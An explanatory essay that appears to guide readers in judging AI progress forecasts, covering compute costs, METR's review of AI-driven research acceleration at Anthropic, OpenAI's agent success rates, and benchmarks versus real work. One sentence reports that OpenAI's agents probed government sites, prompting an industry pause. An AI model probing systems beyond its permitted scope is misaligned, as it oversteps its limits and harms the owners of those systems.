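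This could make METR's horizons expensive to reach. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of running a model on a task by the hours a person would need to do it. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per human hour on tasks at its full 1.5-hour horizon, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5 cost $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, because the data cover few models and OpenAI's prices were partly estimates.

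In February 2026, Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*. He saw room for about ten times more reinforcement learning before it matched pre-training, and probably another tenfold after that. Steady progress through 2026 is therefore consistent with his prediction.

### The replies to Ord

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. Training methods have also improved since o1. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a better method more than doubled the slope. If the slope doubled for frontier models, reinforcement learning would need 100 times the compute, rather than 10,000 times, to match a hundredfold increase in inference.

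Epoch AI's other objection is that high costs don't last. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (pieces of text) to score 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimated in February that the cost of a given capability falls 5–10× a year, and its September headline put the fall in AI's price at 13× a year. If a model can first do a job at ten times a person's wage, a fall of 5–10× a year would bring its cost down to that wage in 12 to 17 months. Benchmarks may overstate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

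Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He argues that longer tasks need more compute for the same reason that people need more hours for them, so rising inference costs are a warning only if they grow as a share of what a person would cost. He suspects that growth in this share wasn't the main source of progress in 2025, but his charts illustrate the idea with invented data. Ord's hourly figures already compare AI costs with human time, so the two largely agree on what to measure. Costs for many more models, plotted by release date, would do much to settle the dispute.

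The replies weaken Ord's claim that high costs will persist, but they don't show that the one-off gain can be repeated. A company can raise its reinforcement learning budget from 1% to 100% of its pre-training budget only once, however well reinforcement learning scales. Some of the speed-up since 2024 should therefore fade unless better methods or another cheap input take over.

### Slowing down on purpose

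Companies can also slow development while they still have money and chips. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after OpenAI's agents had probed government sites. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to call for the industry to coordinate the pace of development.

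If AI time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause would lose about an eighth of a doubling, which is too little to see on METR's chart. If every company paused for six months, horizons would be about a third as long as they would otherwise have been, but they could then grow at the old rate or faster because new chips would have kept arriving during the pause. A lasting limit on compute growth would lengthen the doubling time. If companies delay only the release of their models, public charts will show a slowdown that hasn't happened inside the companies.

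Forecasters therefore have to say whether they assume unhindered progress. A long pause would disprove the prediction that the horizon will reach one month in 2027, but not the prediction that it will do so if nobody pauses.

### Signs that an input is running out

| Indicator | Latest reading | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of newly sold chips | Growing 2.5× a year | Growth stays below 2× after Nvidia's next chips ship in volume |
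| Price of renting chips | Up 30% in early 2026 | Prices keep rising while growth in new capacity falls |
| Revenue of frontier companies | Growing 8× a year in early 2026 | Revenue grows more slowly than spending on compute |
| Investment by the largest cloud companies | About to exceed operating cash flow | Companies cut their plans because they can't raise money |
| Length of training runs | Growing 1.4× a year | Runs stop at about nine months and companies don't add chips to compensate |
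| Reinforcement learning compute | Near or above pre-training compute at some companies | Each further tenfold increase brings smaller gains |
| Cost of a fixed capability | Falling at least 5× a year | The fall slows to the 1.5× a year that better chips provide |
| AI cost per human hour, at the full horizon | Up to $350 in 2025 | The cost rises with each new frontier model and takes longer to fall below human wages |

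## Ask whether AI is speeding up its own development

Shortages of money and chips would matter less if AI took over much of the work of improving AI. Dario Amodei claimed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better successors, which build better successors in turn.

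On 5 November, METR supported part of his claim. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. OpenAI's own figures, published two weeks later, show a much smaller increase. A simple model of how AI can speed up its own development helps in interpreting both results.

### How the loop works

Better AI makes researchers more productive, so they improve AI sooner. But as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, ideas also get harder to find. Let A again be algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises research output by s% and makes the next improvement d% harder. With a fixed staff and a fixed amount of compute,

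growth rate of A ∝ A^(s − d)

The strength of the loop is r = s/d. If r is less than 1, AI improves more slowly with each generation. If r equals 1, A grows exponentially without any new staff or chips. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

In practice, companies keep adding staff and compute, so even a loop that would fade on its own can raise the pace for good. The pace is steady when research output grows as fast as research gets harder. If new staff and compute raise output by i% a year and A grows by g% a year, a steady pace requires

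i + s·g = d·g

This gives g = i/(d − s), compared with i/d if AI gave no help. The loop therefore multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.5, progress settles at twice the pace it would have without AI's help.

A one-time gain in productivity has less effect. If every researcher became twice as productive and stayed that way, the pace of progress would double at first, then gradually fall back to its old level as new ideas became harder to find.

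The table shows how these cases develop if new staff and compute alone would double research output every year. Each figure is the pace of progress compared with the pace just before AI began to help.

| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time doubling of productivity | 1.33× | 1.14× | 1.07× | 1× |
| Loop with r = 0.2 | 1.11× | 1.18× | 1.21× | 1.25× |
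| Loop with r = 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.6× | 1.78× | 2× |
| Loop with r = 0.8 | 1.67× | 2.5× | 3.33× | 5× |
| Loop with r = 1 | 2× | 4× | 8× | Keeps doubling |
| Loop with r = 1.2 | 2.5× | 10× | Infinite after 2.6 years | – |

A doubled pace is therefore hard to interpret. If AI began to help substantially only a year ago, the doubling suggests a loop near the tipping point. If AI has been helping for many years and the pace has settled, it suggests r = 0.5 and no further acceleration. In practice, r can also rise as AI learns to do more research tasks, or fall if something else, such as compute for experiments, becomes the bottleneck.

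### Estimates of the loop's strength

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models several such loops at once. Each loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. Suppose a 10% better model raises research output by 5%, and 10% more research output improves the next model by 4%. The product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the original 10% improvement leads to a further 2%. A rough calculation with existing data suggests that the loops are so far too weak to sustain themselves but are getting stronger. The paper also allows for AI that gets better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work.

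In September, Naam estimated on Noahpinion that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength is comparable to r, the current value is 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually make progress 11% to 25% faster. He expects AI to improve itself with increasing autonomy but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. As evidence that autonomy is still limited, he cites Anthropic's chart of its own research, in which Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

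Runaway progress is much more likely in a later model, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), where progress took off in 49% of simulations. In this model, more capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already handles. With fixed compute and human labour, progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Tadepalli finds that capability probably does and that efficiency is borderline.

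These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wu and Naam estimate how strong the loop is now, while Tadepalli asks what happens as AI takes over more of the research. The 49% is also little better than "we don't know", because uncertainty about efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. Whitfill and colleagues used an efficiency gain of 3.5× a year, while Epoch AI has estimated about 6×, which is over 40% faster on a logarithmic scale.

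METR has also tested how much AI can improve AI training by itself. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each 1% speed-up takes them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, which would have cost roughly $3,750 in human work. Earlier models made no gains that held up. Models that can barely compete with volunteers on this task aren't ready to run AI research alone. But they could still speed it up a great deal as assistants, and METR found that this is mostly how they speed up research at Anthropic.

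### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's description, quoted by thezvi, the evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, though METR says this was rare.

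The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team disagreed about the evidence.

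METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called this figure very uncertain. If the total speed-up is 1.9×, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7×. METR also thought other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

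Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, all the work together gets done only 1.85 times faster. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

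Records of code are more objective but don't measure research directly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this means a researcher's total output more than doubled, if each line is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments still need compute and good ideas get harder to find.

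METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

### Possible errors in the doubling

METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually low, which would make recent progress look faster than it is. If a normal baseline would have been 20% higher, the acceleration falls from 1.9× to about 1.6×, and the lower end of the interval from 1.5× to 1.25×, so a modest error of this kind would shrink the acceleration but not remove it.

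The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's own estimates were lower, at least 1.5× with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7× with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9× by including newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, three of which finished training between July and October. Including them makes sense because a study of research inside a company should use its best models. But a fair comparison must also date old and new models the same way. Suppose progress is constant, and a chart dates older models by their release and new ones by the end of training, three months before release. The latest year then contains 15 months of progress, which looks like an acceleration of 1.25×.

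Catching up with competitors can also look like acceleration. If a company begins the year six months behind the frontier and ends it three months ahead, it has made 21 months of frontier progress in 12. That is 1.75 times the frontier's pace, even if the frontier hasn't sped up. We can't tell from the public scores how much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up, but by those scores the frontier's pace hasn't doubled. The top score rose 12.5 ECI points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, which is close to the 14 a year of Epoch AI's longer trend.

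Mowshowitz's point about unreleased models could explain the difference, but only for a while. If Anthropic keeps improving at twice its old pace, the models it releases on its usual schedule must eventually improve faster too.

AECI also consists mainly of verifiable tasks, whose results a program or another model can check. METR lists this as one reason AECI may overstate the acceleration, and it gives the same caveat for its own time horizons. But METR's summary also reports signs that AECI had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. The uncutnews.ch article *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints that summary in German. The economist Robin Hanson mentions other explanations in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*. The doubling could be a one-time jump, or it could come from shifting compute towards reinforcement learning.

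The speed-up that came with reasoning models is a precedent for Hanson's suggestions. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI agents did far less research than they do now. One good new method has therefore produced an acceleration of about 1.9× before, so an acceleration of that size is not evidence that AI caused it. The argument that AI is the cause has to depend on what METR saw inside the company.

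### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI published its own evidence on 18 November, in a second report under the title *Research acceleration*. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of ECI, against 14 for the public frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's pace is only 17% faster. If AI's help accounted for the whole difference and the pace had settled, r would be about 0.15, in the middle of the range implied by Naam's estimate.

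OpenAI warns that its models score higher on its own version of the index than on the original. If that advantage has grown over time, even the 17% figure is too high. The two periods being compared also overlap, which could hide some acceleration. A cleaner baseline is OpenAI's public record from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, when its models gained just under 15 points a year. The rate of 16.4 points a year is about 11% faster than that. OpenAI was also at the frontier throughout the earlier period, so catching up distorts its figure less than it might distort Anthropic's.

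AI use at OpenAI grew much faster than the scores did. The average researcher ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents also completed more research tasks without help. But these figures measure activity, and OpenAI had already warned in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress would probably not keep up with them. Delay could also explain part of the difference between use and scores, since an idea from October may not reach a finished model until the following year.

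People still supplied most of the central ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This could be an early sign of a stronger loop, but these are a few anecdotes from one company.

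Ordinary growth in research budgets is another possible cause. Garicano and Imas find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. This implies that a constant pace needs ever more money, people and compute, and that companies can go faster for a time by increasing these inputs even more quickly. OpenAI, for example, says that its loss began to improve much faster in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, it attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation.

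OpenAI's loss figures also show how much the answer depends on the measure. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, almost three years later. Pre-training then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 on. The same company can therefore show a steep acceleration in pre-training and a small one on an index of benchmarks. (Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement.)

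METR's data on Anthropic are evidence against the simplest version of the inputs explanation, because training compute didn't grow any faster. Other inputs might have, since Anthropic's revenue rose very quickly in 2026 and could have paid for more researchers and experiments. METR saw data on headcount but still lists causes other than AI as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

### Judging a result with the evidence removed

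METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should for a question this important.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. This is a good reason to withhold the methods that produced the speed-up, but a weaker reason to withhold how large the speed-up was in each area or how METR arrived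 at 80%.

Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI is speeding up its work. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed, so a high figure is also inconvenient. METR reviewed a public and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On this evidence, exaggeration by Anthropic is not the main worry.

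METR is fairly credible. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It also began the project thinking that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the evidence. That is a good reason for outsiders to shift their views somewhat in the same direction, but it can't replace an independent check. Nearly all the data came from Anthropic, and the researchers who saw the data were unsure how they fit together.

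An outsider can therefore reasonably believe that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on verifiable tasks, and that AI's help is one of the causes. The estimate of 80% deserves much less confidence, because it depends on comparing causes that outsiders can't examine. Nobody can tell from the public evidence whether the speed-up is temporary, permanent or still growing. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 fits both a one-time gain that is already fading and a feedback loop that is about to accelerate sharply. A doubling at one company also doesn't establish Amodei's claim about the whole industry, especially when OpenAI's index shows an increase of less than a fifth.

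The public can check this speed-up against Anthropic's new models. If Anthropic's old pace was close to the public frontier's 14 ECI points a year, 1.9 times that is about 27. At five points per doubling, its models' time horizons would double about every 2.3 months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest trend. If its released models gain only 14 or 15 points over the next year, without a pause or a growing delay before release, the doubled pace was temporary or partly an artefact.

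Anthropic could make an earlier check possible. In his statement, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis, including where it stands under its safety policy. To be useful to outsiders, the report would need to include the AECI scores of all Anthropic's main models, dated in the same way, and the growth of staff, experiments and compute over the same period. It would also need results on tasks that Anthropic's researchers had not trained the models for. Wu's paper lists similar things that companies could measure and share. OpenAI has already given up some secrecy by publishing its loss figures, though it did not explain how it achieved them.

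## Check whether gains on tests appear in real work

The figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's pace both come from indexes of test scores. If scores rise faster than models' ability to do useful work, both figures are too high, and forecasts that extend METR's chart to predict when AI will replace researchers are too early. Until September 2026, outsiders had almost no data to check this. Since then, OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) complete the tasks that staff give them.

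### Why tests can outrun work

A program must be able to score METR's tasks, and Witkin quotes METR's own list of the ways this makes them unlike real work. The solution must fit a set format, so the model rarely has to judge what is worth doing. It doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to ration a scarce resource, and few tasks carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, describes the tasks in most AI benchmarks as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas tasks at work often depend on one another and have unclear or changing goals.

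The request "write a function that sorts these records by date" contains everything a model needs. To "find out why last night's training run was slow", someone has to know what speed is normal, which of yesterday's changes might matter and when an explanation is good enough to stop looking. Employees know most of this without writing it down, but the people whose times served as the human baseline in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* were as new to the work as the models.

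The choice of tasks also favours those on which progress is fast, as Lewis argued about benchmarks in general. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models may be able to do within one or two years, so it rarely includes tasks that look out of reach for a decade.

These differences more obviously affect how well models perform than how fast they improve. METR's original study also rated its tasks for "messiness", and models did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. If the same is true of real work, gains there follow gains on tests after a roughly fixed delay. If the delay is growing instead, forecasts based on tests will be further off each year.

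### Naam's two gaps

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between test results and real work is very large and widening. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark trends imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. By his estimate, the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam thinks the forecasters had to work without data from real use and should change their minds now that some exists, but he doesn't accuse them of bad faith.

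He has already adjusted his figure for OpenAI upward to account for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

Part of the gap may come from timing people who know the code to different degrees. METR's own engineers were up to ten times faster on some tasks than the newcomers it timed. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are for people who know the code, dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of about 3 and 4, which is roughly two doublings, or seven months at METR's latest pace. But ten is the top of the range, and Naam is right that this difference doesn't explain the whole gap. His benchmark horizons are also estimates, because he converts them from ECI scores with the five-point rule.

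Google published data for only one period, so we can't tell from its 9-minute figure whether the gap is growing. That part of Naam's argument depends on OpenAI's data.

### Fast and nearly flat in the same data

OpenAI reported in November that agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these four numbers into time horizons. In that formula, the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall by a constant amount each time task length doubles. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are 170 and 339 minutes, one doubling apart.

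| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at 170 minutes | −1.21 | −0.16 | – |
| Log-odds at 339 minutes | −1.90 | −0.62 | – |
| Fall per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 | – |
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 130 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

For October, 50% success means log-odds of 0, which is 0.16 above the value at 170 minutes. Log-odds on the line rise by 0.46 each time the task length halves, so the 50% horizon is about a third of a halving below 170 minutes. Success of 80% means log-odds of 1.39, which the line reaches 3.4 halvings below 170 minutes.

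The same four percentages can therefore support both the claim that real research tasks confirm rapid exponential growth and the claim that reliable performance has hardly improved. The odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the line relating success to task length became flatter. METR's 80% horizon stalled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the same reason.

This rough fit uses two points per month, and the 80% figures lie far outside their range. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, and at 40% it would be 2 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between about 110 and 145 minutes at all three rates. OpenAI's full table by task length should therefore take precedence over this calculation, especially its success rates on tasks shorter than an hour. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is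 partly luck, since he raised the success rates first and this calculation doesn't.

Requests that no model could fulfil make the 80% horizon even harder to interpret. If a fifth of all requests fail because the instructions contradict each other or a tool is broken, no model can beat 80% overall, however much it improves. With those requests left out, the same data give an 80% horizon of 19 minutes in March and 44 in October, a doubling time of about six months. Naam considered this kind of uncertainty and says it doesn't change his conclusions much. But impossible requests can make the 80% horizon look flat even when the model is improving.

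The evidence for growth is firmer because it doesn't depend on the line. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length agents could handle at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. That still appears slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. If the length agents can handle in real work doubles every five months, the gap between tests and work would roughly double each year. If it doubles every 19 months, the gap would grow about sixfold each year. Naam is probably right that the gap is widening, but the public figures leave a lot of doubt about how fast.

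### Which tasks staff hand over

Researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as the models do. In its September report, OpenAI said that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect. A three-hour task might have been tidying up code in March and designing an experiment in October. If so, the models improved more than the success rates show.

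The bias can also go the other way. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth to half of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no change in the model. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September report singles out monitoring and technical help as areas where agent use grew notably, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives a 72% success rate for technical questions. Many of those tasks may be short, though, and if so they would hardly affect the two ranges above.

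OpenAI could settle this by running each new model on the same sample of requests from March, with the code and data as they were then. When the requests differ from month to month, better results could come from better models or from different work.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge task outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. This probably removed much of the vague work that tests also miss. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention, whereas the November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports, so they don't form a single series.

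Models score best on programming tests, yet agents fail most often at some kinds of programming inside a large company's own systems. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, between August and October agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis, 43% of work on research infrastructure, 35% of launching training runs, and 29% of building environments for training and evaluation.

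### What a 46% success rate is worth

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and that giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 25 minutes. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves an average of 83 minutes of work, or 58 after subtracting those 25 minutes. It breaks even at a 14% success rate, which March's agents already exceeded. If delegating and checking take 130 minutes instead, using the same agent wastes an average of 47 minutes per task. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct, so both cases probably occur.

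OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents for three months. These trades were hypothetical, so the exact percentages mean little. But Naam's 16 minutes would be a poor guide to how useful staff find the agents, and METR's horizon is a poor guide to how often the agents finish a job alone.

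### Work that needs judgment

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes some of the work that automatic scoring leaves out. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of fast AI timelines, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

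The models are improving at this work too. METR rates recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless METR's bar measures competent work and its staff wanted something they would run. Two ratings a year apart also aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

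Kapoor has tested agents on open-ended research himself. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, he and Arvind Narayanan describe a "shadow evaluation", in which agents tackle the question from a real but unpublished study. The agents can't find the answer online, and the study's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, review the work. Two agents each got one such question, six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The original authors rejected both resulting papers.

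The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and didn't change course much after that. When their own automated reviews found many of the problems that the experts later raised, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. They also used less than half of their budget, although the instructions encouraged them to use it.

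Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. The logs are better evidence than the reviewers' verdicts, because they show that the agents had the time, money and criticism they needed but failed to use them, and tests with an immediate score rarely require agents to use such resources.

The results look different when a real project has a clear score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person get the same improvement for their money. The Decoder reports values of $0 to $3,300 for six models. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 would buy 22 hours of human work. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. This is real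 work, and the best models can compete with people at it on a scale of days. The result suggests that much of the gap between tests and work depends on whether an agent can quickly find out that it is wrong.

### From faster coding to more software

The best-known study of AI at work found that it slowed people down. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it.

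The slowdown finding is now out of date, because both the models and the tools have changed. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's February 2026 view that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier. But METR calls its newer data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, because of selection effects. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and does nothing for the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer keeps the first kind out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, the trial will find no saving. It also gets harder to find people who will work without AI as it becomes more useful. METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another source of evidence.

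The trial's lasting finding is the gap between how fast people felt they worked and how fast they actually worked. That gap is a good reason to distrust survey estimates that staff give of their own productivity, including the twelvefold figure from Anthropic.

AI also speeds up coding more than it increases software releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A bottleneck could explain the gap between coding and releases. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, releases speed up by a factor of 1.3. Developers may also be producing more code than they need. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests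 that demand may be a further limit, since people may not want more software even if companies can make it.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor built a general theory around such limits in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous, people also need evidence that AI is reliable before they can depend on it. So Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods keep improving quickly.

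Their theory is compatible with METR's chart, but they dispute the claim that effects on the world grow as fast as test scores. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that gains shrank at each step from code to releases to downloads, which fits the theory well.

The strongest reply is that if AI can automate AI research, progress could accelerate within a few companies that adopt each new model immediately, without waiting for the rest of the economy. Agent use at OpenAI rose elevenfold within five months, much faster than electric motors spread. But the company's models have improved only slightly faster than the public trend, and the rejected papers suggest that judgment still limits progress even where adoption does not.

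*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) raises another objection, that AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies because people can start using it without waiting for their institutions. A capable agent could also do part of the adapting itself by reading the manuals and using the software a company already has, so the company wouldn't have to rebuild as factories did for electricity. This seriously weakens the comparison with electricity, and it will matter more as agents become more reliable. For now, agents lack much of the context that employees have, and someone still has to check their work.

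Adoption may also speed up suddenly. If a company has to check every result, its savings are limited, however often the agent succeeds. Once failures are rare enough to skip most of the checks, savings could jump, much as all-or-nothing scoring turns steady progress into a leap. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that adoption will take decades therefore depends on reliability improving slowly. Measuring the 80% horizon on a fixed set of real tasks would help to test this. If that horizon starts to double every few months, their timetable will look much too long.

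## Score what named experts predicted

It will be many years before anyone can score Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that adoption will take decades. But many other predictions about AI have passed their deadlines, including several by people who still lead the public debate. Scoring them takes care, because people often quote predictions without their conditions and then disagree about what would have counted as success.

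### A procedure

1. Find the original words, not a headline or a later summary.
2. Write down the date, the threshold, the deadline and any stated probability. If the statement makes several claims, score each one separately.
3. Choose the test and the data before looking up the outcome.
4. Record "right", "wrong", "late" (it happened after the deadline) or "too vague". If the deadline hasn't passed, record "open".
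5. Look for the forecaster's reply, and change the verdict only if the original words support it.

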